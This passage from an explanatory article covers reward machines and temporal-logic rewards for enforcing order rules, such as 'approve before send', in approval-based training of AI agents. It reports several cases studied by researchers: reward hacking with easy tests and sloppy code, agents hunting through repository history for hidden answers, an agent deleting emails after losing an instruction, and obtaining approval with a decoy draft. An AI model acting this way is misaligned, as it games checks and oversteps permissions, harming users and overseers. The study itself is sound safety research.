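# Reward machines and history-dependent rewards for approval-based training of AI agents

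## Background: rewards, histories and approval

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program with a numerical reward. The program acts and receives a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the program so that it collects more reward in future. The reward usually depends on a single step, but many rules that people want an AI agent to follow concern the order of steps. For example, a clerk must check a caller's identity before opening the caller's account. A reward that enforces such a rule has to depend on earlier steps. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) proposed one way to do this, the reward machine, which is a small finite-state machine attached to the reward. Approval-based training is defined by the source of the reward, which is a person's or a model's judgement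 of each action.

### States, actions and rewards

The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), divides the world into an agent, which chooses actions, and an environment, which is everything else. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the situation, called the state, and picks an action. One step later it receives a reward, which is a single number, and a new state. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state, and training changes the policy. For an agent built on a language model, an action can be quite large. In *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026), an action is a complete response, which may contain reasoning text, a tool call or a final answer, and the policy chooses it based on the whole interaction so far.

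Training aims at the return, the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones weighted less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The weight γ, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. If three steps bring rewards of 0, 0 and 1, then with γ = 0.9 the return from the start is 0.81, so the first action gets credit for a reward two steps later. With γ = 0 the return is 0, and the first action gets no credit. Sutton and Barto call an agent with γ = 0 "myopic". A value function gives the average return from a given state if the agent follows a given policy from then on. Almost all reinforcement learning algorithms estimate one, because it summarizes distant consequences in a number that is available now.

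The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which the textbook covers in its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. In such a process, the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The chapter's example is a robot that collects empty cans and whose battery is either high or low. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or recharge. If it searches on a low battery and the battery runs out, someone has to rescue it and the reward is −3. The reward for any step depends only on the battery level before, the action, and the battery level after, not on earlier events such as how long the robot searched that morning. A reward of this form, r(s, a, s′), is a Markov reward. A history-dependent, or non-Markovian, reward depends on the sequence of states and actions so far.

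### A rule about order

An agent might have to write a report from a confidential file and send it to someone outside the company. It may send the report only if an approver has agreed since the agent last read the file.

| What happened before the send | May the agent send? |
|---|---|
| Agent reads file, writes report; approver agrees | Yes |
| Agent reads file, writes report | No, nobody has agreed |
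| Approver agrees; agent reads file, writes report | No, the permission came before the reading |
| Agent reads file, writes report; approver agrees; agent reads file again | No, the second reading cancelled the permission |

The final action is the same in all four rows, including the recipient and the attachment. A reward that depends only on the action must therefore be the same in every row, and if the designer wants +1 in the first row and −1 in the other three, any value is wrong for at least one row. Making the reward depend on the state as well doesn't help if the state consists of a file on disk, a finished report and an open mail program, since those are also the same in every row. If the reward is positive, an agent that skips the request for permission gets it sooner than an agent that asks.

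Rules like this are older than language models. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) used "no Send after FileRead" as a first example of a policy that a monitor can enforce by watching a program run. Such rules are also common in the work that companies now give to agents. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test case in which a customer asks a retail agent to return a camera. The shop's policy is to confirm the customer's identity before anything else, but the agent looked up the order at once and disclosed the details, even though a guardrail model was checking its output. Looking up an order is an ordinary action for a retail agent, and it broke the policy here only because it came before the identity check.

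*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that for some combinations of environment and task, no Markov reward makes the acceptable policies better than all the others. In one example, an agent moves on a grid, its state is its position, and its task is to always move in the same direction. Four policies are acceptable, one per direction, but no Markov reward makes all four better than every other policy.

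A smaller example from Abel and colleagues shows why. There are two states and two actions, and the agent must use each action in exactly one state. It can take action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second, or the reverse. If a Markov reward makes both of these policies optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state. Taking action 1 in both states is therefore also optimal, but the task forbids it. Under a Markov reward, the best action in one state does not depend on what the agent does in the other, but this task requires that dependence. Such failures are not confined to contrived cases. Abel and colleagues also drew random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the tasks had no Markov reward.

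### Who keeps the record

The task is still learnable, but the state leaves something out. Sutton and Barto treat the Markov property as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that makes a difference for the future. In the example, one extra entry is enough. It is "yes" if the agent has read the file and nobody has agreed since, and "no" otherwise. The reward is then Markov again, because it can give −1 to a send when the entry is "yes" and +1 when it is "no".

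Gaon and Brafman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, also add a variable to the state. Their robot should bring coffee only if someone has asked for it and has not yet received it, so the variable records whether an order is open. They say that such an addition is always possible "except for pathological cases". If the reward is right but the agent's own state lacks the variable, they explain, the agent may learn to make coffee always or never, whatever anyone has asked for, depending on how often people order it and how much trouble it is to make. The record therefore has to be available both where the reward is computed and where the agent chooses its actions.

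The original problem is formally called a non-Markovian reward decision process (NMRDP), which combines Markov dynamics with a history-dependent reward. In general, this reward assigns a number to every finite sequence of states and actions. There are infinitely many such sequences, so practical work is limited to rewards that can be determined from a finite summary of the history.

In practice, designers must decide who keeps the summary and what goes into it. An agent that keeps its own summary can lose important information, although it seems a natural choice because a language-model agent already chooses its actions based on its history. Long histories do not fit into a model's context, so agents that run for hours periodically replace theirs with a summary, a step known as compaction. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a user of the agent OpenClaw, told it to suggest which emails to delete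 and added "don't action until I tell you to". Her inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction, and the agent began deleting emails. Willison (2026) reproduced her account on his weblog.

Evidence from real coding sessions suggests this was more than bad luck. In the sessions examined in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times more often than specifications of what to build. Forced compaction barely changed the benchmark scores of models with long contexts, so a developer who watched only the scores could easily miss the loss. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) lists unauthorised tool calls, disclosure of withheld information, and skipped verification steps as likely results.

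A component outside the agent can keep the record instead. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built one at Google, called *Sapien*. Before the agent starts, a language model translates the user's request into a policy over sequences of tool calls. A separate program then tracks the agent's progress and blocks any call that the policy does not permit at that point. Even assuming an attacker who controls the agent completely, these policies ruled out 93–95% of the attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark and 62–85% on the Toolathlon benchmark. On Toolathlon, a plain list of permitted tools ruled out about half as many. Sapien blocks forbidden calls while the agent runs, whereas a reward with the same record would be used to make the agent less likely to attempt them.

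The record often needs to hold details of past events as well as their order. Tiffany and colleagues discuss the request "refund the person who sent me money last week". If the record holds only the order of actions (first list the transactions, then send money), the agent can still pay any amount to anyone, so the record must also hold the sender and the amount. Kamath and colleagues found the same need in the retail case, where their rule requires that an earlier identity lookup succeeded and that the person it found owns the order. In the running example, "the approver has agreed" does not specify which text the approver agreed to, or for which recipient.

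### Approval and outcomes

Everything so far holds whatever the source of the reward. Today the reward commonly comes from the outcome. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes training coding agents in real software repositories, where a passing test suite counts as a solved task. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that many methods for agents that work over many turns give a single reward to the whole trajectory, and that the longer the interaction, the harder it is to tell which step deserved the credit. In the running example, a reward for "the client received an accurate report" is the same for a permitted send as for a leak. A designer could have the final check read the whole log and deduct points for violations. That would be a history-dependent reward, but it would still arrive as one number at the end.

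In approval-based training, the reward is an approver's judgement of each action. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, write the approval of action a in state s as δ(s, a). They require only that δ(s, a₁) be greater than δ(s, a₂) whenever the approver prefers a₁ to a₂ in that state. An ordinary reward measures the immediate value of a step, while approval also covers the action's consequences, as far as the approver can foresee them. For example, the approver gives a shortcut a lower score if it looks likely to cause trouble later. Because each score already accounts for these consequences, training does not have to add up later scores. Uesato and colleagues therefore set γ = 0, which makes the optimisation horizon, the number of steps of reward used to evaluate an action, equal to one.

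The drawback is that this approach depends on the approver's foresight. The theoretical results assume that the approver knows the environment well enough for step-by-step approval to lead to the best total return. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a method from Google DeepMind, uses the same short horizon and adds an explicit forecast of how useful each action will be later.

The word "approval" has two meanings here. It can mean permission, as when the approver in the example agrees to a send, which is an event in the history like the reading of the file. It can also mean the reward an approver gives by scoring an action during training. The same person may do both.

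δ(s, a) depends only on a state and an action, so it is a Markov reward. If the state does not show whether a permission is in force, an approver who sees a finished report, a mail program and a proposed send must guess whether the send is permitted. Moving from outcomes to approval therefore does not solve the problem of order by itself, because the approver also needs the record of earlier events.

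### Reward hacking

Any reward, including approval, can differ from what its designer meant. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, which occurs when optimising an imperfect proxy for the true reward leads to poor results by the true reward. A proxy is unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. Across all policies, including those that choose actions at random, an imperfect proxy is unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant, so hardly any useful reward is guaranteed to be unhackable.

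*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) classifies reward hacking by the number of steps it takes. In a single-step hack, the agent receives a high reward for one undesired action. In a multi-step hack, the agent earns a high return through an undesired strategy of at least two steps, each of which is necessary. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from the environment that it could take into account.

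Their coding experiment includes both single-step and multi-step hacks. The agent first writes tests for a problem and earns reward if they are valid and correct. It then writes code and earns reward for passing those tests. Code that looks up and returns the expected answers is a single-step hack. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced a multi-step hack, in which the agent wrote correct but very easy tests and then sloppy code that passed them. This hack needs both steps, because the easy tests do no harm on their own and the sloppy code would fail a proper set of tests.

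Current coding agents show the same tendency outside such small experiments. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks with visible tests and held back a second set of tests that combined the same features as real use would. Every frontier agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did less well on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. Gui removed the answers from the environment, and nearly every model still searched for them, first in the repository's history, then in its stored objects, then across the file system. When an answer is available, this is also a multi-step hack, because the agent is rewarded only if it both finds the answer and submits it.

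A one-step horizon removes the agent's incentive to write the easy tests, because the reward for the second step doesn't count toward the first. Making approval depend on earlier steps links the steps again, because getting permission now changes the reward for sending a message later. This is true whether the agent asks honestly or gets permission with a harmless draft that it replaces before sending. The question is whether approval can depend on the sequence of steps, and what drawbacks that would have.

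## Writing a rule about sequences as a reward: temporal logic and its limits

Nobody can write out a separate reward for each of infinitely many histories. In the 1990s, researchers in automated planning dealt with this problem by writing the reward as a handful of formulas in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order in time. A program then worked out what an agent has to remember to know which formulas are true.

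### A reward on the whole history

An NMRDP has the same parts as a Markov decision process: a set of states S, a starting state s₀, a set of actions, and a probability for each next state given the current state and action. Only the reward is different. It assigns a number to each finite sequence of states:

R : S* → ℝ

Here S* is the set of all such sequences. An agent that passes through the states s₀, s₁ and s₂ receives R(s₀), then R(s₀, s₁), then R(s₀, s₁, s₂). The value of a policy is the average discounted sum

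V = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₀, s₁) + γ²R(s₀, s₁, s₂) + …]

and the policy may base each action on the whole sequence so far. Actions can enter the history too, if each state lists what the agent has just done.

*Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2006) gives an example in which an agent can move between two states, s₀, where a fact p is false, and s₁, where p is true. The agent earns a reward only the first time p becomes true. The history s₀, s₀, s₁ therefore ends with a reward and s₀, s₁, s₀, s₁ does not, although both end in the same state.

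Fast algorithms already existed for ordinary Markov decision processes, so the usual approach is to convert the NMRDP into one by adding information about the past to each state. The actions and their probabilities stay the same. Every history of the old process must match exactly one history of the new process, and the two must have the same reward at every step. An optimal policy for the converted process is then optimal for the original, as long as the agent keeps the extra information up to date. In the example, one bit recording whether p has been true before is enough, so two states become four.

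Working out this information by hand is difficult for larger problems. In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) presented an algorithm that derives it automatically from a reward written in temporal logic.

### Formulas about the past

Their language, past linear temporal logic, adds a few operators to ordinary logic with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨). The formula "previously f" is true if f was true one step ago. The formula "f since g" is true if g was true at some step, possibly the present one, and f has been true at every step after that. "Since" can be used to define "once f", which is true if f is true now or was true at any earlier step.

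The designer attaches a number to each formula, and the reward for a step is the sum of the numbers attached to the formulas that are true at that point. In the patterns below, f is something the agent should achieve and c is a command.

| Formula | When it pays |
|---|---|
| f | Whenever f is true (a Markov reward) |
| once f | At every step from the first f onward |
| f ∧ ¬(previously once f) | Only at the first f |
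| f ∧ once c | At every f after the first command |
| f ∧ previously (¬f since c) | At the first f after each command |

The running rule needs three events: *read*, *approve* and *send*. The yes-or-no entry from the previous section, which records a reading with no approval since, becomes a formula called lock:

lock = (¬approve) since read

The reward is then a list of two pairs:

- send ∧ lock : −1
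- send ∧ ¬lock : +1

Two short histories with the same four events in a different order show how this works.

| Step | First history | lock | Second history | lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | read | true | approve | false |
| 2 | write | true | read | true |
| 3 | approve | false | write | true |
| 4 | send | false, so +1 | send | true, so −1 |

At step 4 of the first history, lock is false because the only reading was at step 1 and an approval at step 3 made "¬approve" false. In the second history, lock is true at step 4 because the reading was at step 2 and no approval came at step 3 or 4. The approval at step 1 makes no difference because it came before the reading.

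A designer might instead have written the permission as "(¬read) since approve" and penalized every send made when that formula is false. The two versions agree once either event has happened, provided both never happen in the same step. If the agent has neither read the file nor received approval, the first version lets it send and the second does not. The English rule, "only if an approver has agreed since the agent last read the file", leaves this case open, so the designer has to decide it when writing the formula.

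### From a formula to a memory

The conversion rests on one identity:

f since g = g ∨ (f ∧ previously (f since g))

In other words, a "since" formula is true now if g is true now, or if f is true now and the whole formula was true one step ago. For the running rule this gives

lock now = read now ∨ (¬approve now ∧ lock before)

The agent can therefore replace the history with one bit. A reading sets the bit to true, an approval sets it to false, and any other event leaves it unchanged.

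For arbitrary formulas, the 1996 algorithm uses an operation called regression. Given a formula and the latest state, regression computes what must have been true one step earlier for the formula to be true now. It works piece by piece, replacing a plain fact with "true" or "false" according to the latest state, replacing "previously f" with f, and expanding a "since" formula using the identity above. For lock, regression gives "true" after a reading, "false" after an approval, and lock itself after anything else.

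The algorithm then builds the converted process outward from the starting state. In the simple version, it labels each state with every part of the reward formulas that is true of the path so far. To label a successor, it regresses each part through the new state and checks whether the old label makes the result true. Most of these parts carry no information about the past. In the running rule, only lock adds information beyond the current state.

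The simple version can still record unnecessary history. Thiébaux and colleagues give an example of a process with four states and a reward whenever q is true and p was true two steps earlier. The simple conversion produces eight states. But in one of the original four, p is true, q is false, and no action can change either, so the reward can never come and the past no longer matters. A more careful version of the algorithm first computes which formulas can still affect the reward from each state. It produces six states here, but in the worst case that first step takes time and space exponential in the length of the formulas.

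Both versions list every state, which is a problem when a state consists of many separate facts, since twenty yes-or-no facts already give about a million states. *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1997) avoids the list by adding new yes-or-no facts, called temporal variables, to the description of the state. Together with the current facts, these variables must determine whether each reward formula is true and what their own values will be at the next step.

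To find such a set, the method takes every part of the formula whose main operator is temporal and puts "previously" in front of it, unless it already begins that way. The running rule gets one variable, t = previously lock. The reward needs lock itself, which is read ∨ (¬approve ∧ t), and the same expression gives the value of t at the next step. A nested formula works in the same way. For "once (p since (q ∨ previously r))" there are three variables:

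- t₁ = previously (the whole formula)
- t₂ = previously (p since (q ∨ previously r))
- t₃ = previously r

The formula is true exactly when q ∨ t₃ ∨ (p ∧ t₂) ∨ t₁ is true, which no longer mentions the past.

### How large the memory gets

The 1997 method adds at most one binary variable per temporal operator, but k variables can multiply the number of states by 2ᵏ. If twenty confidential files each require a separate permission, the running rule needs twenty variables, which have about a million possible combinations.

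The wording of a time limit also affects how much an agent must remember. To know whether the approver agreed exactly ten steps ago, the agent must remember whether an approval came at each of the last ten steps, which takes ten bits. If a permission instead lapses after ten steps, the agent only needs to count the steps since the last approval.

A large number of states need not make the problem hard, because algorithms for structured processes can skip variables that turn out not to matter. Bacchus and colleagues give the example of a robot that earns a reward for delivering an item within five steps of an order. In bad weather the delivery may be too risky to attempt, and once the algorithm has established this, it stops distinguishing between histories with and without a recent order. The careful 1996 conversion cannot drop this distinction, because it has to work for every policy the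 agent might follow, including bad ones.

Such savings are not guaranteed. Suppose an agent is rewarded when q is true and p was true exactly n steps ago, and an action will probably make q true at an unpredictable time within the next n steps. The best time to take that action can depend on exactly which of the last n steps p was true in. Bacchus and colleagues note that every decision tree for such a policy may be exponentially large in n.

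### Formulas about the future

People often phrase rules in the other direction: after reading the file, send nothing until someone approves. In a future-looking logic this becomes

always (read → (¬send until approve))

"Until" has a strong and a weak reading. Under the strong reading, approval must eventually come, so an agent that reads the file, sends nothing and never hears from the approver has broken the rule. Under the weak reading, the same agent has complied, because approval need not come as long as the agent sends nothing.

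Thiébaux and colleagues use the weak reading in their language, $FLTL, where the dollar sign means "the reward arrives now". For instance, "¬p until (p ∧ $)" gives a reward the first time p is true. After each step, progression rewrites the formula into what it still requires of future steps, and the rewritten formula serves as the memory. The conversion happens during the search, which suits algorithms that explore only a small part of the process and may have to stop at any moment. The result is as small as possible without looking beyond the states that the search has reached. The minimal 1996 conversion can produce a smaller result, but it does most of its computation before the search begins.

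A third family of languages assumes that every history ends. Camacho, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Markovian Rewards Expressed in LTL*, use linear temporal logic over finite traces, abbreviated LTLf. Their example is a care robot that earns 100 if its patient takes medicine, but not before lunch:

(eventually medicine) ∧ (¬medicine until lunch)

The method translates each formula into a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states and reads the history one step at a time. The automaton in this example accepts once it has read lunch and then medicine. Each step of the original process is then split into three: the agent acts, the automaton moves, and the reward arrives. The discount factor is replaced by its cube root so that three small steps discount as much as one original step. In the worst case, the size of the converted process is doubly exponential in the length of the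 formula. A formula about the past needs at most one bit of memory per temporal operator, so its worst case is only singly exponential. This is a good reason to write approval rules with past operators such as "since".

Camacho and colleagues also show that a correct conversion can still leave a problem that is very hard to solve in practice. In one test, an agent had to pass every course of a degree in an order that respected the prerequisites, and the reward came only at the end. With four years of four courses each, none of five planning algorithms earned the reward in 30 trials, because they did not search far enough ahead. The researchers then added potential-based shaping, which gives small rewards for progress through the automaton without changing which policies are optimal. With shaping, all five algorithms succeeded in all 30 trials.

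Temporal logic also cannot express some rules that a program could check. Thiébaux and colleagues point out that no formula of past temporal logic can reward a run of p-steps only when its length is even. Past temporal logic also cannot express a rule that rewards equal numbers of steps to the left and to the right. A reward machine can express the first rule but not the second.

### What a memory adds and what it cannot add

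The conversions enlarge the state. If the designer has to keep the states as they are, some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward. Abel and colleagues prove this for each of three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories of a fixed length, as in "reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or at least the subgoal in under twenty".

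Whether a Markov reward can express a task sometimes depends on how strictly one defines "express". Suppose there are two states and two actions, and every policy is acceptable except the one that takes action 2 in both states. No Markov reward makes exactly the three acceptable policies optimal, because any reward that makes all three optimal makes the fourth optimal too. If each acceptable policy only has to beat the unacceptable one, a slightly lower reward for action 2 in each state is enough. The task from the previous section, in which the agent had to use each action in exactly one state, cannot be expressed even under this weaker definition.

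Abel and colleagues also give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward or reports that none exists. It compares the acceptable policies with those that differ from them by one action, and solves a set of linear inequalities. For a small environment with known probabilities, a designer can therefore check whether a task needs a memory before adding one.

Adding memory to the state solves the two tasks from the previous section. If the state includes the agent's first action, a reward can require a different action in the second state, or the same direction on every later move. No memory can solve another counterexample from the same paper, in which the task is to prefer one of two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Both policies produce the same histories, so every reward that depends on histories gives them the same value.

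In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study three further classes of task. They ask whether a Markov reward can rank all policies correctly, including the imperfect ones. This ranking matters because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment. A Markov reward would always exist if the task were only to make one given policy optimal and that policy always took the same action in the same state.

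In the first class, the agent has several goals, each with its own reward. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can combine them only as a weighted sum. This excludes strict priorities, maximising the worst-off goal, and maximising one goal subject to a minimum on another. A company might want the last of these for its reporting agent, so that it is as useful as possible while leaking in at most 1% of episodes. With a weighted sum, enough useful reports can always make up for a leak.

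A memory doesn't change this result. Suppose policy X never sends anything and policy Y sends every report without asking. A third policy follows Y in a random 1% of episodes and X in the rest. The company prefers this mixture to X, because it does some useful work and stays within the company's limit, and it prefers X to Y. But under any reward on histories, the mixture's average return lies between those of X and Y, so it can't be higher than both. A memory can still enforce a limit inside each episode, for example by rewarding a report only if no leak has happened so far.

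The second class involves risk. A designer may prefer a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has the higher average. Economists model this preference by applying a curved function, such as a logarithm, to the total. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can reproduce the effect of such a function when the discount factor is at least 0.5. If two Markov rewards rank all trajectories alike, one return must equal the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus a constant, and a curved function does not fit this form. Markov rewards fail here because a cautious agent's next choice can depend on how much it has already earned. Adding a memory that holds the running total solves the problem, at least when episodes have a fixed length. If the agent receives the square root of its total at the end, the certain 5 is worth about 2.2 and the gamble averages about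 1.7.

Skalse and Abate call the third class modal tasks, since they depend on what the agent could have done. An example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". In any one known environment, a Markov reward can express this, because the designer can list the states from which the agent can return. Except in trivial cases, no single reward works in every environment. Remembering the past doesn't help, because a history contains only what happened, not what was possible. The temporal logics above have the same limitation. For an office agent, "do nothing that cannot be undone" is a modal rule, but "ask before you send" is not.

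### Rules without a deadline

The planning methods assume that the transition probabilities are known, but a learning agent has to estimate them from experience. This is a problem for rules with no time limit, such as "never leak the file" or "eventually deliver the report".

Discounting is one source of the trouble. Suppose one route delivers the report at the next step with probability 0.9, and another delivers it with certainty but takes 100 steps. The second route is better under "eventually deliver", but with a reward of 1 on delivery and γ = 0.99, the first is worth about 0.89 and the second about 0.37. A different reward might fix this case, but Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that no discounted reward gets every case right. For some sets of states and actions, any reward the designer picks in advance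 will favour a worse policy under some transition probabilities. The proof covers rewards that depend on the entire history, so adding memory doesn't solve the problem. It also applies to "never" rules. Using the long-run average reward instead of a discounted sum solves the problem for both kinds of rule.

A deeper limit applies whatever reward the designer uses. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that a learning algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy after a bounded number of interactions if and only if the formula is finitary. A formula is finitary if there is a fixed number H such that the first H steps of any history determine whether it satisfies the formula. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's probability of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible.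 The bound on interactions may depend on ε, δ, the formula and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

The argument uses two environments. In each, the agent starts in state g and has two actions. One leads to a good state h with a small probability p and otherwise leaves the agent in g. The other leads to a bad state q with the same probability. The agent cannot leave h or q. The environments differ only in which action leads to h and which leads to q. Under the rule "eventually h", repeating the action that leads to h succeeds with certainty in the long run, and repeating the other always fails.

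Until the agent has seen a transition out of g, it can only guess which environment it is in. A guarantee therefore requires at least

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

interactions. For δ = 0.1 and p = 0.001 this is about 1,600, and for p = one in a million it is about 1.6 million. Since p is unknown and can be as small as one likes, no fixed number is enough for all environments. The rule "never q" fails in the same two environments for the same reason. Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every formula that is not finitary. They also ran existing learning algorithms on these environments, and the number of samples needed rose steeply as p fell.

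Alur and colleagues independently proved the result for "never" rules, and they attribute it to such rules being extremely sensitive to small errors. An agent that repeats an action forever is certain never to leak the file if the action's probability of leaking it is zero, but certain to leak it eventually if that probability is one in a million per step. No finite amount of experience can rule out the second case. A discounted reward is less sensitive because events in the far future hardly count.

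The reward for the running rule is still well-defined, because the history so far determines at every step whether lock is true, and a penalty for a forbidden send can arrive immediately. With the bit in the state, the agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and algorithms with finite-sample guarantees exist for discounted rewards in such processes. But the guarantee covers the discounted sum of penalties, not the probability that no forbidden send ever happens. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of −1 that lies 500 steps ahead is discounted to about −0.007.

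From a finite record, an observer can tell that an agent has broken a "never" rule, since one forbidden send is enough, but not that it never will. The observer can also tell that an agent has satisfied an "eventually" rule once it delivers the required report, but can't conclude that it has broken the rule before then, because the report might still arrive later.

Yang and colleagues list several ways around their theorem. An algorithm can give a guarantee if it has the smallest transition probability in the environment, though it is hard to see who could supply that number for an agent on the open internet. An algorithm can also report its own estimate of how good its policy is, but that estimate may guarantee nothing.

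The most practical option is to limit the episode's length. "No forbidden send in the first 200 steps" is finitary with H = 200, and so is "deliver the report within 200 steps". Yang and colleagues prove that rules like these are learnable by adding a memory to the state and turning the problem into one with a fixed number of steps. Many agent tasks end after a limited number of steps anyway, so the restriction often makes little difference.

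It does change how useful the guarantee is. Suppose an action has a one-in-a-million chance of leaking the file, and the agent takes it at every step. Over a 200-step episode, the risk is about 0.02%, so an algorithm with a tolerance of ε = 1% may well return a policy that includes this action. If the company runs 10,000 episodes, the chance of at least one leak is about 86%.

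## The reward machine: a finite memory attached to the reward

The conversions in the previous section turn a temporal formula into a small memory that changes at every step. A designer can also write such a memory directly, as a list of memory states with rules for moving between them and a reward for each move. This is called a reward machine. It produces the right reward and also helps the agent learn faster, because an algorithm that has the rules can calculate what the same step would have earned in every other memory state.

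### Definition

The designer starts by choosing a set P of events that a program can detect, such as *read*, *approve* and *send*. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define a machine over these events by five parts:

- U, a finite set of memory states
- u₀, the memory state in which every episode starts
- F, a set of terminal states, which end the episode
- δᵤ, a transition function, which gives the next memory state
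- δᵣ, a reward function

Both functions take the current memory state and the set of events that have just happened:

δᵤ : U × 2ᴾ → U ∪ F

δᵣ : U × 2ᴾ → ℝ

Here 2ᴾ is the set of all subsets of P. The machine reads a subset at each step because a step can contain several events or none. F is empty if the task never ends. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this a simple reward machine, since its rewards are plain numbers. In their full version, each memory state has its own Markov reward function r(s, a, s′), so a machine could reward a permitted report according to its quality. The simple kind is enough for the running example.

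Published definitions differ in small ways. In the 2018 paper, Toro Icarte and colleagues attached the reward to the pair of old and new memory states. They had no terminal states, so a finished task moved to a state that gave no further reward. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) also uses pairs, but it has one accepting and one rejecting state to distinguish success from failure.

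The machine receives information about the environment only through a labelling function, L : S × A × S → 2ᴾ, which takes one step (the old state, the action and the new state) and returns the events in it. If the approver writes "fine, but hold it until Monday" and L returns only *approve*, the machine records the permission but not the condition. The designer normally has to write L by hand for each environment and task. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) avoids this by replacing the named events with formulas that test the raw observation. Agents trained this way did as well as agents with ordinary reward machines.

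A single time step runs in this order:

1. The agent sees the environment state s and the memory state u, and chooses an action a.
2. The environment moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a).
3. The labelling function returns the events σ = L(s, a, s′).
4. The machine pays the reward δᵣ(u, σ).
5. The machine moves to u′ = δᵤ(u, σ). If u′ is terminal, the episode ends. Otherwise the next step starts from s′ and u′.

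The reward depends on the old memory state u, so a send earns the reward for a permitted send only if the machine recorded the permission at an earlier step.

### The running example as a machine

The reporting agent needs three memory states and two terminal states, *done* and *breach*. Each cell of the table gives the next memory state and the reward.

| Memory state | *read* | *approve* | *send* |
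|---|---|---|---|
| u₀: file not read | u₁, 0 | u₀, 0 | u₀, 0 |
| u₁: read, not approved since | u₁, 0 | u₂, 0 | breach, −1 |
| u₂: read and approved | u₁, 0 | u₂, 0 | done, +1 |

A step without any of these events, such as editing the report, gives a reward of 0 and doesn't change the memory state. Reading moves the machine to u₁ from every state, and an approval changes the memory state only in u₁. For the history *read*, *approve*, *read*, *send*, the machine moves to u₁, then u₂, then back to u₁, and ends in breach.

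The formula in the previous section needed only one bit because it also gave a reward of +1 when the agent sent a report before reading anything. This machine gives no reward for such a report, which is empty, so it needs a third state to distinguish "never read" from "read and approved".

The table covers one event at a time, but the transition function must be defined for every subset of P. If a single step can contain both *read* and *approve*, the designer has to choose the next state, and u₁ is the cautious choice. The designer doesn't need to make this choice if every action is one tool call that causes at most one event.

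Suppose the agent can read the file (and write the report in the same step), ask for approval, or send. The approver always agrees, and γ is 0.9. The value of each memory state follows by working backwards from the end:

V(u₂) = 1

V(u₁) = 0 + 0.9 × V(u₂) = 0.9

V(u₀) = 0 + 0.9 × V(u₁) = 0.81

To check that no other choice is better, the same calculation gives the value of every action, if the agent acts optimally afterwards:

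| Memory state | Read | Ask | Send |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | **0.81** | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| u₁ | 0.81 | **0.9** | −1 |
| u₂ | 0.81 | 0.9 | **1** |

The best actions are to read, then ask, then send. Asking or sending in u₀ wastes a step, which lowers the value by 10%. Rereading the file in u₂ lowers the value by 0.19, because the agent has to ask again.

If the approver sometimes refuses, the values change but the actions keep the same ranking. If each request succeeds half the time, u₁ is worth about 0.82. If the approver never agrees, asking forever is worth 0, which is still better than the −1 for sending without permission.

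### Why the agent has to see the memory

Toro Icarte and colleagues show that a reward machine and an environment together form an ordinary Markov decision process, called the product. Its states are pairs (s, u), and its transition probabilities are

p′((s′, u′) | (s, u), a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise.

The current pair and the environment's transition determine the next memory state, so the memory adds no randomness. As in the earlier conversions, the reward is Markov over the enlarged states, in this case because it depends only on the current pair, the action and the next environment state. Any standard algorithm will therefore work. The product has |U| times as many states as the environment, which is three times as many in this example.

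All this assumes that the policy receives u. Suppose instead that the machine still computes the reward correctly, but the agent sees the same screen at every step and has no memory. It must then use the same probabilities in u₀, u₁ and u₂. If it always reads or always asks, it earns 0. Always sending also earns 0, since it only ever sends empty reports. Choosing at random can do better. If the agent reads with probability x, asks with probability y and sends with probability z, the value from the start is

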